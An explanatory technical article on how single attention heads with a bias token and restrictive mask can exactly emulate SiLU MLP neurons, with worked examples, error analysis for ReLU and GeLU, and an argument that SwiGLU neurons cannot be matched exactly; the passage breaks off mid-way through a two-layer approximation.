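# Implementing MLP neurons with attention heads, and what attention-only transformers can compute

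## What are attention heads, MLP neurons and attention-only transformers?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes predictions from it, usually about which token comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most later versions still alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the sequence. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers or FFNs, transform the content of each position separately. An attention layer is made up of units called attention heads, and an MLP layer of units called neurons.

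Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that one very small attention head can exactly implement one neuron of certain types, even though heads and neurons look quite different. We need a little notation to state this result precisely and judge how much follows from it.

### The residual stream

Take a text of N tokens. A transformer represents it as a table X with N rows, one per position, and D columns. Each row starts out as a list of D numbers that encodes the token at that position and, in many designs, its place in the order. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this table the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. A layer reads X, computes another N-by-D table, and adds that table on:

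```
new X = X + layer(X)
```

The residual stream at any depth is the starting table plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The width D was 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and reaches the tens of thousands in large models.

Later layers receive only the sum of X and the table added to it, so two mechanisms that add the same table have the same effect on the rest of the network. A set of attention heads is therefore a valid replacement for an MLP layer exactly when the heads' outputs sum to what the MLP layer would have added.

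Real transformers also rescale the rows at each layer, which is called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their main equations, on the grounds that most of it merges into the neighbouring weights, leaving a variable scaling factor.

### Attention heads

An attention head has two matrices of learned numbers, both D-by-D, called QK and OV. Its output is

```
h(X) = masked-softmax(X QK Xᵀ) X OV
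```

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. The formula is easiest to read from the inside.

The product X QK Xᵀ is an N-by-N table of scores. Its entry in row i and column j is xᵢ QK xⱼᵀ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the rows of X for positions i and j. This score determines how strongly position i attends to position j. QK stands for "query" and "key", the older names for what positions i and j each contribute to the score.

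Softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For scores s₁, …, s_N, the weight on position j is

```
exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))
```

Only differences between scores count here: adding the same constant to a whole row leaves its weights as they were.

The mask is an N-by-N table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if position i may attend to position j. Huben and Morris multiply the exponentials by the mask before dividing by their sum, so forbidden positions get weight exactly 0 and the weights of the allowed positions sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues set the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which has the same effect. Each row needs at least one allowed position to avoid division by zero. The mask is part of the architecture and does not change with training or with the text.

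Language models normally use the causal mask, under which a position attends to itself and to earlier positions only. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, spell out the point of it: the output at the first t positions depends only on the first t tokens, so the model can use it to predict token t+1 without having had access to the answer. With one row per attending position, the causal mask has a 1 wherever j ≤ i. (Huben and Morris print the inequality the other way round, which would hide the past and expose the future. It is a slip, and their own description in words is correct. The reversed inequality would be right in the notation of Phuong and Hutter, who store positions as columns.)

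Row j of the table X OV is what position j contributes to any position that attends to it. "OV" stands for "output" and "value". Multiplying the attention weights by X OV gives each position a weighted average of these rows. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two matrices have separate jobs: QK determines where information comes from, and OV determines what the head copies and where in the row it writes it.

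A case with two positions and D = 2 shows all the parts at work. Let the rows of X be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), and let

```
QK = |  0    0 |        OV = | 0  2 |
     | ln 3  0 |             | 0  0 |
```

The only nonzero score is from position 2 to position 1, and it equals ln 3, about 1.1. Under the causal mask, position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever the score. Position 2's scores, ln 3 and 0, have exponentials 3 and 1, so its weights are 0.75 on position 1 and 0.25 on itself. The OV matrix doubles the first number in a row and puts it in the second column, which gives (0, 2) for position 1 and (0, 0) for position 2. The head's output is (0, 2) in row 1 and 0.75 × (0, 2) = (0, 1.5) in row 2. Adding this to the residual stream gives (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), so some of the content of position 1 has moved to position 2.

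In practice, a head's two D-by-D matrices are always products of thinner ones. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, QK is a D-by-d matrix times a d-by-D matrix, divided by √d to keep the scores from growing too large, and OV is a similar product. The number d, called the head's internal dimension, caps the rank of both matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions in a row that the head can use. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads per layer with internal dimension 64, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 heads per layer with internal dimension 128. The smallest possible internal dimension is 1, and the head in the example has this dimension. Such a head needs only four lists of D numbers, two for QK and two for OV.

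Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the outputs, so one can add heads to a layer without changing the existing ones.

### MLP layers and their neurons

An MLP layer also takes in X and returns an N-by-D table. Leaving out constant terms, it is

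```
f(X) = α(X V1) V2
```

Here V1 is a D-by-l matrix, V2 is an l-by-D matrix, and α is an activation function, a fixed function of one number that the layer applies separately to each entry of X V1. The number l is often 4D; Vaswani and colleagues used D = 512 and l = 2048. The formula doesn't mix rows, so unlike in attention, the output at position 7 doesn't depend on what is at position 6. The formula omits the constant terms (biases) that most real MLP layers include, but the weight matrices can supply them if one column of X always holds a 1.

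The layer splits into l independent pieces. Write vᵢ for the i-th column of V1 and wᵢ for the i-th row of V2. Then, for a single row x of the residual stream,

```
f(x) = α(x·v₁) w₁ + α(x·v₂) w₂ + … + α(x·v_l) w_l
```

Each term is one neuron, with an input vector v, an activation function α and an output vector w. The neuron computes the weighted sum x·v, applies α to it, multiplies w by the result, and adds the scaled vector back to the row. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same decomposition to interpret MLP layers neuron by neuron.

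To continue the example, suppose a neuron has v = (3, −1) and w = (1, 0), and α keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For the row (1, 2), the weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the neuron adds (1, 0). For the row (0, 2.5), the sum is −2.5, so the neuron adds nothing.

MLP layers resemble attention. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats each neuron's input vector as a key and its output vector as a stored value, and points out that the layer would be a standard key-value memory if a softmax replaced the activation function α. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so each weight depends on every score. In an MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on its own weighted sum, so it makes sense to try replacing neurons one at a time.

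Four functions come up repeatedly. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It is also what softmax becomes when there are only two scores: the weight on the first is the sigmoid of their difference, and the 0.75 in the example above is σ(ln 3). The other three are activation functions:

- ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), the function in the neuron example and in the original transformer.
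- SiLU(x) = x σ(x), the input times its own sigmoid.
- GeLU(x) = x Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable comes out below x.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, describe GeLU as a smoothed ReLU. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 according to the sign, while GeLU and SiLU multiply it by a factor that slides from 0 to 1. All three nearly agree far from zero and differ around it:

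| x | ReLU | SiLU | GeLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.142 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.858 | 2.996 |

Stretching SiLU brings it closer to the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel give x σ(1.702x) as a fast approximation to GeLU. This is a generalised SiLU, a function of the form a₁ SiLU(a₂x) for constants a₁ and a₂. Many recent language models instead use SwiGLU, a gated design in which each neuron multiplies a SiLU-type activation by a second weighted sum of the same row. Such a neuron has two input vectors, so it does not fit the formula α(x·v) w.

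### Attention-only transformers

An attention-only transformer has a residual stream and attention layers but no MLP layers. The title *Attention Is All You Need* is a little misleading on this point, because Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and convolution that earlier translation models relied on but kept an MLP in every layer.

Removing the MLP layers removes most of a transformer's parameters. An attention layer of the usual proportions has about 4D² parameters across all its heads, D² for each of the four sets of thin factors. An MLP layer with l = 4D has 8D². MLP layers therefore hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as Elhage and colleagues remark.

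Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. They study small attention-only transformers because these models are linear once the attention weights are held fixed, so researchers can multiply out the matrices and see what each path through the model does. Elhage and colleagues took this approach in 2021, partly for the more practical reason that they had had much less success understanding MLP layers.

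### Can a head do a neuron's job?

A neuron works within one position and gets its nonlinearity from α, while a head combines positions and has only the softmax as its nonlinearity. Can one head, or a few, add to the residual stream exactly what a given neuron would add? If not, how close can they come? And what would this require in extra heads, extra rows and columns, unusual masks and computing time?

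Much of the confusion about what attention "can do" seems to come from mixing up this question with two others.

Emulating a particular MLP layer, with its V1, V2 and α, means constructing attention heads whose outputs sum to f(X). The emulation is exact if the sum equals f(X) for every X, and approximate if the error stays below a stated bound, usually for tables X whose entries do not exceed a certain size. In both cases, the heads' weights are computed from the MLP layer's weights, without training.

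Universal approximation is a property of an architecture as a whole. An architecture has it if, for every continuous function on a bounded set of inputs and every tolerance, some network of that architecture approximates the function within the tolerance. The network may be enormous, and its layers need not resemble those of any existing model. If standard transformers of some type can approximate a class of functions, and each of them can be converted exactly into an attention-only transformer, then the converted models can approximate the same class. The reverse does not follow, because even if we know that some attention-only network approximates a function closely, we may still know little about how to replace the MLP in layer 12 of a given model or what resources that would take.

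Measuring trained performance requires training an attention-only transformer from random weights and comparing it with a standard one given the same data, parameter count or computing time. Huben and Morris write that their result makes it "theoretically possible to train an attention-only transformer" that matches a standard one, and they leave open whether it could compete on training or inference speed. The claim about training slightly overstates the result, because a conversion theorem shows only that good weights exist and doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find them from a random start.

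Researchers can test how well a trained attention-only model performs without emulating MLP neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* cites 2019 work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who moved the feed-forward parameters into the attention layers as permanent extra items to attend to, and reports that this works in practice. Those items share one softmax with the ordinary positions, so they compete for weight in a way that neurons do not. The success of such a model therefore does not show how to rewrite a neuron as a head.

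## How can one attention head compute one MLP neuron?

A neuron's output at position 7 depends only on row 7, so the obvious first attempt is a head whose mask lets each position attend only to itself. Such a head cannot do the job. Softmax over a single score gives a weight of 1 whatever the score is, so QK has no influence, and the formula for the head shrinks to

```
h(X) = X OV
```

Each output row is then a fixed linear function of the matching input row. Huben and Morris turn this into a positive result, their Theorem 7: with this mask and OV = W, a head applies any linear map W to every row. (If W has a higher rank than the head's internal dimension allows, several heads can each supply a part of it.)

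SiLU is not linear. A linear function that maps 3 to 2.858 must map −3 to −2.858, but SiLU(−3) is −0.142. More heads with the same mask don't help, because sums and compositions of linear maps are still linear. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so it is always in this situation.

The head can compute a nonlinear function of x only if its attention weights vary with x, so it needs at least two positions to divide its attention between. Huben and Morris add one extra position with fixed content, the bias token, because the content of a second position from the text would change from text to text and affect the output.

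### The construction for a single row

Take one row x and a SiLU neuron with input vector v and output vector w. The head has to add

```
SiLU(x·v) w  =  σ(x·v) × (x·v) w
```

The right-hand side is a number between 0 and 1 times a vector that depends linearly on x. A head's output from an attended position has the same form, since it is an attention weight times a linear function of that position's row. So the softmax can compute σ(x·v) and the OV matrix can compute (x·v) w.

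For the softmax part, let the head score its own position 0 and the bias token −x·v. The weights are then

```
own position:  exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−x·v))     =  σ(x·v)
bias token:    exp(−x·v) / (exp(0) + exp(−x·v))  =  σ(−x·v)
```

For the OV part, let the head read (x·v) w from its own position and the zero vector from the bias token. The output is

```
σ(x·v) (x·v) w  +  σ(−x·v) 0  =  SiLU(x·v) w
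```

This is exactly the neuron's output. If x·v is large and positive, nearly all the attention stays on the position itself, and the head outputs nearly (x·v) w. If x·v is very negative, nearly all the attention goes to the bias token, which contributes nothing, so the output is close to zero.

The score that depends on x goes on the bias token, where it is linear in x because the second factor is the bias token's fixed row. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a score of x·v on the token's own position and 0 on the bias token would give the same weights. But the score of a position with itself is x QK xᵀ, in which x occurs twice. Replacing x by −x leaves this score unchanged but changes the sign of x·v, so no choice of QK makes the two equal for every x, unless every row contains a known constant.

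In the paragraph previewing their proof, Huben and Morris mistakenly swap the two weights, writing that softmax([−x, 0]) equals [σ(x), σ(−x)] instead of [σ(−x), σ(x)]. The proof itself has the scores in the right order.

### Theorem 3

To write this as a real attention head, the QK and OV matrices need some way to tell the bias token from ordinary positions. Huben and Morris add one row and one column to the residual stream:

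```
X ⊕ [1]  =  | X  0 |
            | 0  1 |
```

The new row, the bias token, has a 1 in the new column and 0 everywhere else. The ordinary rows have a 0 in the new column. The symbol ⊕ means placing two matrices corner to corner and filling the rest with zeros.

Theorem 3 then runs as follows. Let f(X) = α(X V1) V2 be an MLP layer with l neurons and no constant terms, and let α be a generalised SiLU, α(x) = a₁ SiLU(a₂x). Then there are l masked attention heads h₁, …, h_l, acting on tables with N+1 rows and D+1 columns, such that for every N-by-D table X

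```
f(X) ⊕ [0]  =  h₁(X ⊕ [1]) + … + h_l(X ⊕ [1])
```

The theorem also gives the matrices. The head for neuron i, with input vector vᵢ and output vector wᵢ, has

```
QK   =  a₂ | 0  −vᵢ |
           | 0   0  |

OV   =  a₁a₂ | vᵢwᵢ  0 |
             |  0    0 |

mask =  | I  1 |
        | 0  1 |
```

The top left block is D-by-D in QK and OV, and N-by-N in the mask. The D-by-D matrix vᵢwᵢ is the product of the column vᵢ and the row wᵢ. In the mask, I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the 1 to its right is a column of ones. The mask therefore lets each ordinary position attend to itself and the bias token, and lets the bias token attend only to itself.

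The proof consists of multiplying these out, first for a layer with one neuron v, w and with a₁ = a₂ = 1. The table of scores comes to

```
(X ⊕ [1]) QK (X ⊕ [1])ᵀ  =  | 0  −Xv |
                            | 0   0  |
```

In row j, the mask keeps only the 0 on the diagonal and the −xⱼ·v at the right-hand end. Softmax turns them into σ(xⱼ·v) and σ(−xⱼ·v), as in the single-row calculation. The OV matrix supplies (xⱼ·v) w for position j and zero for the bias token, so row j of the output is SiLU(xⱼ·v) w.

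The construction for a plain SiLU neuron also handles the constants a₁ and a₂, because a neuron that computes α(x·v) w = a₁ SiLU(a₂ x·v) w is a plain SiLU neuron with input vector a₂v and output vector a₁w.

Neurons and heads both add their outputs to the residual stream, so one head per neuron can implement the whole MLP layer. Two neurons probably can't share a head of this kind, because a head assigns a single weight to its own position, however large its internal dimension, and two neurons with different input vectors generally need two different sigmoids.

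Because of the zeros in f(X) ⊕ [0], the heads add nothing to the bias token's row or the extra column. After the addition, the residual stream is (X + f(X)) ⊕ [1], which combines the original layer's output, X + f(X), with an unchanged bias token that the next layer can use.

### An example with numbers

Let D = 2, v = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), with SiLU as the activation function. Take a text of two positions with rows x₁ = (1, 2) and x₂ = (1, −4). The weighted sums are x₁·v = 1 + 1 = 2 and x₂·v = 1 − 2 = −1, so the neuron is active at the first position and mostly inactive at the second.

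The table with the bias token and the two matrices of the head are

```
X ⊕ [1] = | 1   2  0 |   QK = | 0  0  −1   |   OV = | 2  −1    0 |
          | 1  −4  0 |        | 0  0  −0.5 |        | 1  −0.5  0 |
          | 0   0  1 |        | 0  0   0   |        | 0   0    0 |
```

Multiplying out gives the scores, and applying the mask and the softmax gives the weights:

```
scores  = | 0  0  −2 |   weights = | 0.881  0      0.119 |
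          | 0  0   1 |             | 0      0.269  0.731 |
          | 0  0   0 |             | 0      0      1     |
```

At position 1, the two allowed scores are 0 and −2. Their exponentials are 1 and 0.135, so position 1 gives 0.881 of its attention to itself and 0.119 to the bias token. The OV matrix maps position 1 to (4, −2), which is 2w, so the head outputs 0.881 × (4, −2), or about (3.52, −1.76). Computing the neuron directly gives the same vector, since SiLU(2) = 1.762 and the output is 1.762 × (2, −1).

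At position 2, the score on the bias token is +1, so position 2 keeps only 0.269 of the attention. The OV matrix maps position 2 to (−2, 1), which is −w, so the output is 0.269 × (−2, 1), about (−0.54, 0.27). This again agrees with the neuron, since SiLU(−1) = −0.269.

Without the mask, position 1 would have three scores, 0, 0 and −2, and would give positions 1 and 2 a weight of 0.468 each. The head would then output about (0.94, −0.47) at position 1, a blend of the neuron's outputs for two different rows. The construction so far assumes that the architecture allows this mask and leaves open whether an ordinary causal model can imitate it.

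A second neuron in the same layer has input vector (0, 1) and output vector (0, 1). Its head has the same mask and reads the same table. At position 1 the neuron's weighted sum is 2, so the head adds (0, 1.76). At position 2 the sum is −4, so the head adds (0, −0.07). Together, the two heads add (3.52, 0) at position 1 and about (−0.54, 0.20) at position 2. Both heads use the original rows, not each other's results, just as the neurons in one MLP layer run in parallel.

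### What the head has to store

The QK and OV matrices above look wasteful, with (D+1)² entries each and most of them zero. But both have rank 1, so four lists of D+1 numbers are enough:

```
query   =  a₂ (v, 0)
key     =  (0, …, 0, −1)
value   =  a₂ (v, 0)
output  =  a₁ (w, 0)
```

The QK matrix is the query list as a column times the key list as a row, and the OV matrix is the value list as a column times the output list as a row.

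The query and the value are the same list because the weighted sum x·v occurs twice in SiLU, once inside the sigmoid and once multiplied by it. With two different lists, the head would compute a gated neuron, which is one weighted sum times the sigmoid of another. The key doesn't depend on the neuron and only picks out the bias token, so all the heads can share it. As Huben and Morris point out, each head therefore has only two lists of its own, one for v and one for w. The MLP layer already stored these numbers for that neuron, so converting the layer neither adds nor removes learned parameters.

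The paper's version of the factors also includes a √(D+1) in the key, which cancels the √(D+1) that divides the scores. The usual convention divides the scores by the square root of the internal dimension, which is 1 here, so no correction would be needed.

Huben and Morris conclude that an MLP neuron *is* an attention head with internal dimension 1 and a very restrictive mask. This seems fair as a statement about functions, at least for neurons with the right activation function. The converse does not follow. A typical head in a language model attends to many positions and copies content between them, and Theorem 3 does not show how to turn such a head into a neuron.

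Huben and Morris note that in the 2019 design by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, a single permanent item, (0, …, 0, 1), shared by all heads, could serve as the bias token without taking up an extra position. The ordinary positions would still need the restrictive mask.

### From three attention layers to one

Theorem 7 covers the two linear maps of an MLP layer, V1 and V2. Theorem 8 of Huben and Morris covers the activation function by itself: D heads can compute α(X), the table obtained by applying a generalised SiLU to every entry of X. It is a special case of Theorem 3, with V1 and V2 both equal to the D-by-D identity matrix, so that each neuron reads one column and writes to the same column. (The printed proof has the N-by-N identity, which is a slip, since the matrix has to match the columns of X and not its rows.)

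These separate pieces are close to the form in which the idea first appeared. Huben posted a first version online on 31 January 2023, and it used three attention layers for every MLP layer:

1. The first layer applies V1. Each position attends only to itself, and the heads write the l weighted sums into extra columns of the residual stream, added as scratch space.
2. The second layer applies SiLU to the scratch columns, with one head per column. Each position divides its attention between itself and a bias token.
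3. The third layer applies V2, adds the result to the original D columns, and resets the scratch columns to zero so that the next MLP layer can use them.

When the second layer runs, the weighted sum s is already in the residual stream, and an attention layer can only add to that stream. To replace s with s σ(s), the head has to add −s (1 − σ(s)). It does this by reading −s from its own position and giving that position the weight 1 − σ(s), the reverse of the arrangement in Theorem 3.

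Six days later, on 6 February, Huben posted an addendum that merged the three layers into one. He had noticed that a single neuron and a single head both read the row linearly, apply a nonlinearity (the activation function or the softmax), and write linearly to the residual stream. With well-chosen matrices, one head can therefore carry out all three steps of one neuron, and the scratch columns become unnecessary.

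Huben also gave a second argument, based on what Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads. When one head reads what a head in an earlier layer wrote, the pair acts like a single head whose table of attention weights and OV matrix are the products of the two heads' tables and OV matrices. In the first and third layers of the three-layer version, every position attends only to itself, so their tables are identity matrices and the combined head keeps the middle layer's attention weights. Its OV matrix is V1, times a matrix that selects the i-th scratch column, times V2. That product is the i-th column of V1 times the i-th row of V2, which is the vᵢwᵢ of Theorem 3.

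After the merger, the middle layer has to compute its scores from the original row instead of the scratch columns, so vᵢ moves into the QK matrix. The weighted sum is no longer stored in the residual stream and doesn't need to be subtracted, so the head can add SiLU(x·vᵢ) wᵢ directly.

Both early versions used a large constant in the scores and N+1 extra columns recording each row's position to keep positions from attending to one another. This made them accurate only to within a small error. The paper with Morris, dated 15 September 2023, put the restriction into the mask instead, which removed the position columns and made the equality exact.

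| Version | Attention layers per MLP layer | Width of the residual stream (for l = 4D) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2023 | 3 | 5D + N + 1 | within a small error |
| 6 February 2023 | 1 | D + N + 1 | within a small error |
| 15 September 2023 | 1 | D + 1 | exact |

The work also appeared at Mathematics of Modern Machine Learning (M3L), a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. Huben and Morris's abstract for the workshop covers the neuron result and the conversion of whole transformers, but omits the separate theorems on linear maps, activation functions and masks.

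### The demonstration code

Huben published Python code for both early versions. The code computes each component twice, once in the ordinary way and once with attention heads, and compares the results on random matrices with N = 20 and D = 30. For the three-layer version, the components were SiLU, the linear maps and ordinary attention, and the largest errors were around 10⁻¹⁴. For the one-layer version, the components were a complete MLP layer and ordinary attention, and the largest errors were around 10⁻¹³.

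Errors of this size are expected from rounding in 64-bit arithmetic. The large constant adds practically nothing to them, because Huben used 1000, and exp(−1000) is so small that 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The code is therefore good evidence that the algebra has no sign or index mistakes, which is useful for a construction with so many blocks and minus signs.

The test on random matrices doesn't show how the method would perform in a whole model. Huben says he did not test how errors propagate through several layers, and both early versions leave out layer normalisation. Rounding errors are probably a minor worry, since they accumulate in a standard transformer too. Testing only on random matrices may be a more serious limitation for the early versions, because the constant has to exceed every attention score that occurs in normal use, and the test doesn't show how large those scores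 become in a trained network.

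## Which activation functions and MLP designs does the construction cover?

Theorem 3 is exact for generalised SiLU functions, a₁ SiLU(a₂x), where a₂ sets the shape and a₁ only scales the output. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le studied the same family in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) under the name Swish, x σ(βx), which equals SiLU(βx)/β. Swish is the linear function x/2 at β = 0 and approaches ReLU as β grows.

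Networks can also learn β during training. In one image classifier, the learned values ranged from 0 to 1.5, with a peak near 1. Theorem 3 assumes one activation function for the whole layer, but its proof builds each head separately, so each neuron could have its own β and the conversion would still be exact.

ReLU and GeLU are not in the family. A model that uses either can be converted after its activation function is replaced with a close member of the family. The conversion itself is exact, so all of the error comes from the replacement.

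### How large are the errors for ReLU and GeLU?

For ReLU, the replacement is SiLU(kx)/k = x σ(kx) with a large constant k. It differs from ReLU(x) by |x| σ(−k|x|). Huben and Morris give the maximum of this error as 0.2785/k, at x = ±1.278/k. (They print the approximation itself as SiLU(x)/x, which is just the sigmoid. The error formula belongs to SiLU(kx)/k.)

With k = 10, the error is largest at x = ±0.128, where it is 0.028, and falls to 0.00005 at x = ±1. Increasing k shrinks the error but never to zero, because ReLU has a corner at 0 and an attention head's output is a smooth function of its input.

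GeLU is harder to approximate in one respect, because there is no constant we can increase to reduce the error. The replacement SiLU(1.702x)/1.702 has a largest error of 0.0203, at about x = ±2.27. At x = 2.27 the error hardly matters, because GeLU is 2.244 and the replacement is 2.223. At x = −2.27 the values are −0.026 and −0.047, so a mostly inactive neuron contributes nearly twice what it should.

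Hendrycks and Gimpel give a second approximation to GeLU, which they used in all their experiments:

```
0.5x (1 + tanh(√(2/π) (x + 0.044715x³)))  =  x σ(1.596x + 0.071x³)
```

A head can't compute the right-hand side because it contains a cubic term, and a head's scores are at most quadratic in x. A sum of several generalised SiLUs with different values of a₂ could approximate GeLU more closely than one does, but each would need its own head.

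An MLP layer sums the outputs of its neurons, so their errors add up too. If each of l neurons has an activation error of at most ε, the layer's output is off by at most

```
ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_l|)
```

where |w| is the length of w. For GeLU with 2048 neurons and output vectors of length 1, the bound is about 42, which is too loose to be much use. The actual error is probably far smaller, because few neurons will be at their worst point together and their output vectors point in different directions. But one can't simply assume that the errors average out. SiLU(kx)/k is never larger than ReLU(x), so in a ReLU layer all the activation errors have the same sign, and only the directions of the output vectors can make them cancel. Nor are weighted sums near zero rare: in an image classifier that Ramachandran and colleagues trained with SiLU, a large percentage of them fell between −5 and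 0.

The next layer then receives a slightly wrong residual stream and may enlarge or shrink the error. For ReLU, a large enough k can in principle bring the final error below any tolerance, because on bounded inputs each layer enlarges an incoming error by at most some fixed factor, and the slope of SiLU(kx)/k stays below about 1.1 for every k. For GeLU with one head per neuron, the error has a fixed size, and its effect has to be measured experimentally.

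Huben and Morris do not bound the error of a whole converted model or measure how the replacement affects a trained model. The nearest evidence comes from training, where Hendrycks and Gimpel found that plain SiLU usually did worse than GeLU. They recommend a close approximation to Φ, such as the one with the factor 1.702.

### What else can the same head compute?

The construction uses a special choice of matrices for the attention head. Other choices give other kinds of neuron, with the same mask and bias token.

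Suppose the head reads nothing from its own position and reads w from the bias token, with a score of x·v on the bias token. It then adds σ(x·v) w, which is a neuron with the sigmoid as its activation function. There is a side effect, because the bias token attends to itself and so has w added to its own row. Two such heads can cancel this side effect. Give them input vectors 2v and −2v and output vectors w and −w. Their additions to the bias token's row sum to zero, and at every other position they add

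```
(σ(2x·v) − σ(−2x·v)) w  =  tanh(x·v) w
```

So a tanh neuron takes exactly two heads.

The gated neuron that results from different query and value lists is more useful. With a vector g in the query and another vector u in the value, the head adds

```
σ(g·x) (u·x) w
```

This is a neuron of a gated linear unit, or GLU. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced GLUs in convolutional layers, which read several neighbouring positions at once. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) used them in the MLP layers of a transformer, where each neuron reads a single row. This version matches the head exactly. Huben and Morris do not discuss gated layers, but the extension needs no new idea, because a GLU neuron has three lists of numbers and the head can hold all three.

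### Why is SwiGLU out of reach?

Shazeer also tried gates other than the sigmoid. He trained 12-layer encoder-decoder transformers to fill in missing stretches of text, and cut the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third to offset their extra weight matrix. The log-perplexities after 524,288 training steps (lower is better) were:

| MLP layer | What one neuron multiplies w by | Growth with the size of x | Log-perplexity |
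|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU(v·x) | linear | 1.683 |
| GeLU | GeLU(v·x) | linear | 1.679 |
| ReLU | ReLU(v·x) | linear | 1.677 |
| GLU | σ(g·x) (u·x) | linear | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | (g·x) (u·x) | quadratic | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g·x) (u·x) | quadratic | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g·x) (u·x) | quadratic | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GeLU(g·x) (u·x) | quadratic | 1.633 |

The two designs in this table that one head computes exactly, SiLU and GLU, both did worse than all four designs with quadratic growth. The differences are small but probably real, since repeated shorter runs of the same design varied by only 0.003 to 0.010. The results don't show that quadratic growth is the cause, and Shazeer offered no explanation for them.

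SwiGLU is widely used. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Theorem 3 does not cover a model just because the model uses SiLU, since the SiLU may be part of a SwiGLU neuron. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) finds that the SiLU activation is the only component shared by its own model, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In at least one of them, Qwen3, the SiLU is inside a SwiGLU neuron, as Shi and Fu (2026) point out in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*.

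A SwiGLU neuron differs from a GLU neuron by one factor:

```
SiLU(g·x) (u·x) w  =  (g·x) × σ(g·x) (u·x) w
```

The head cannot produce SwiGLU's extra factor of g·x, because its attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and what it copies is linear in x. If g·x and u·x both equal 100, the GLU neuron adds 100w and the SwiGLU neuron adds 10,000w.

Adding heads or layers doesn't remove the obstacle, as long as the layers don't normalise their rows. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that a head's output is a weighted average of the rows of X OV, and an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them.

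Now let r be the length of the longest row in the residual stream, counting the bias token. Each head adds at most c r to any row, where the constant c depends only on the head's OV matrix. After a layer with m heads, no row is longer than

```
(1 + c₁ + … + c_m) r
```

Each further layer multiplies the bound by another such constant, so after any fixed number of layers the rows have length at most C r for some constant C. Their length therefore grows at most linearly with the input.

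If g and u are nonzero, some row e has g·e > 0 and u·e ≠ 0. On the input te, the neuron's output grows in magnitude like t² as t increases, so it eventually exceeds any multiple of t. No finite set of heads can therefore equal the neuron on all inputs. The same argument applies to bilinear, ReGLU and GEGLU neurons.

Attention heads cannot exactly match a SwiGLU neuron even on a small ball of inputs. Both compute analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point, and two analytic functions that agree on a ball agree everywhere. Heads that matched the neuron on the ball would therefore match it on all inputs, which the growth argument rules out.

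### Approximating a SwiGLU neuron with two attention layers

Approximation on bounded inputs is still possible, and the calculation is short. Adding SiLU to its mirror image gives

```
SiLU(t) + SiLU(−t)  =  t (σ(t) − σ(−t))  =  t tanh(t/2)
```

For small t this is close to t²/2. Two SiLU neurons can therefore compute an approximate square. Squares give products, because (a+b)² − (a−b)² = 4ab. With S(t) = SiLU(t) + SiLU(−t) and a small constant δ,

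```
ab  ≈  (S(δ(a+b)) − S(δ(a−b))) / (2δ²)
```

The right-hand side uses four SiLU terms. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, proved more generally that four neurons with any smooth nonlinear activation function can approximate a product as closely as desired. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses another standard identity for its multiplication network, 2ab = (a+b)² − a² − b², which would need three squares and so six heads here.

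To emulate a SwiGLU neuron, take a = SiLU(g·x) and b = u·x:

1. In the first attention layer, one head computes a and writes it into a spare column of the residual stream.
2. In the second attention layer, a and x are both in the row, so a+b and a−b are ordinary weighted sums of its entries. Four neuron-emulating heads compute the four SiLU terms and add them with output vectors w/(2δ²) and −w/(2δ²).

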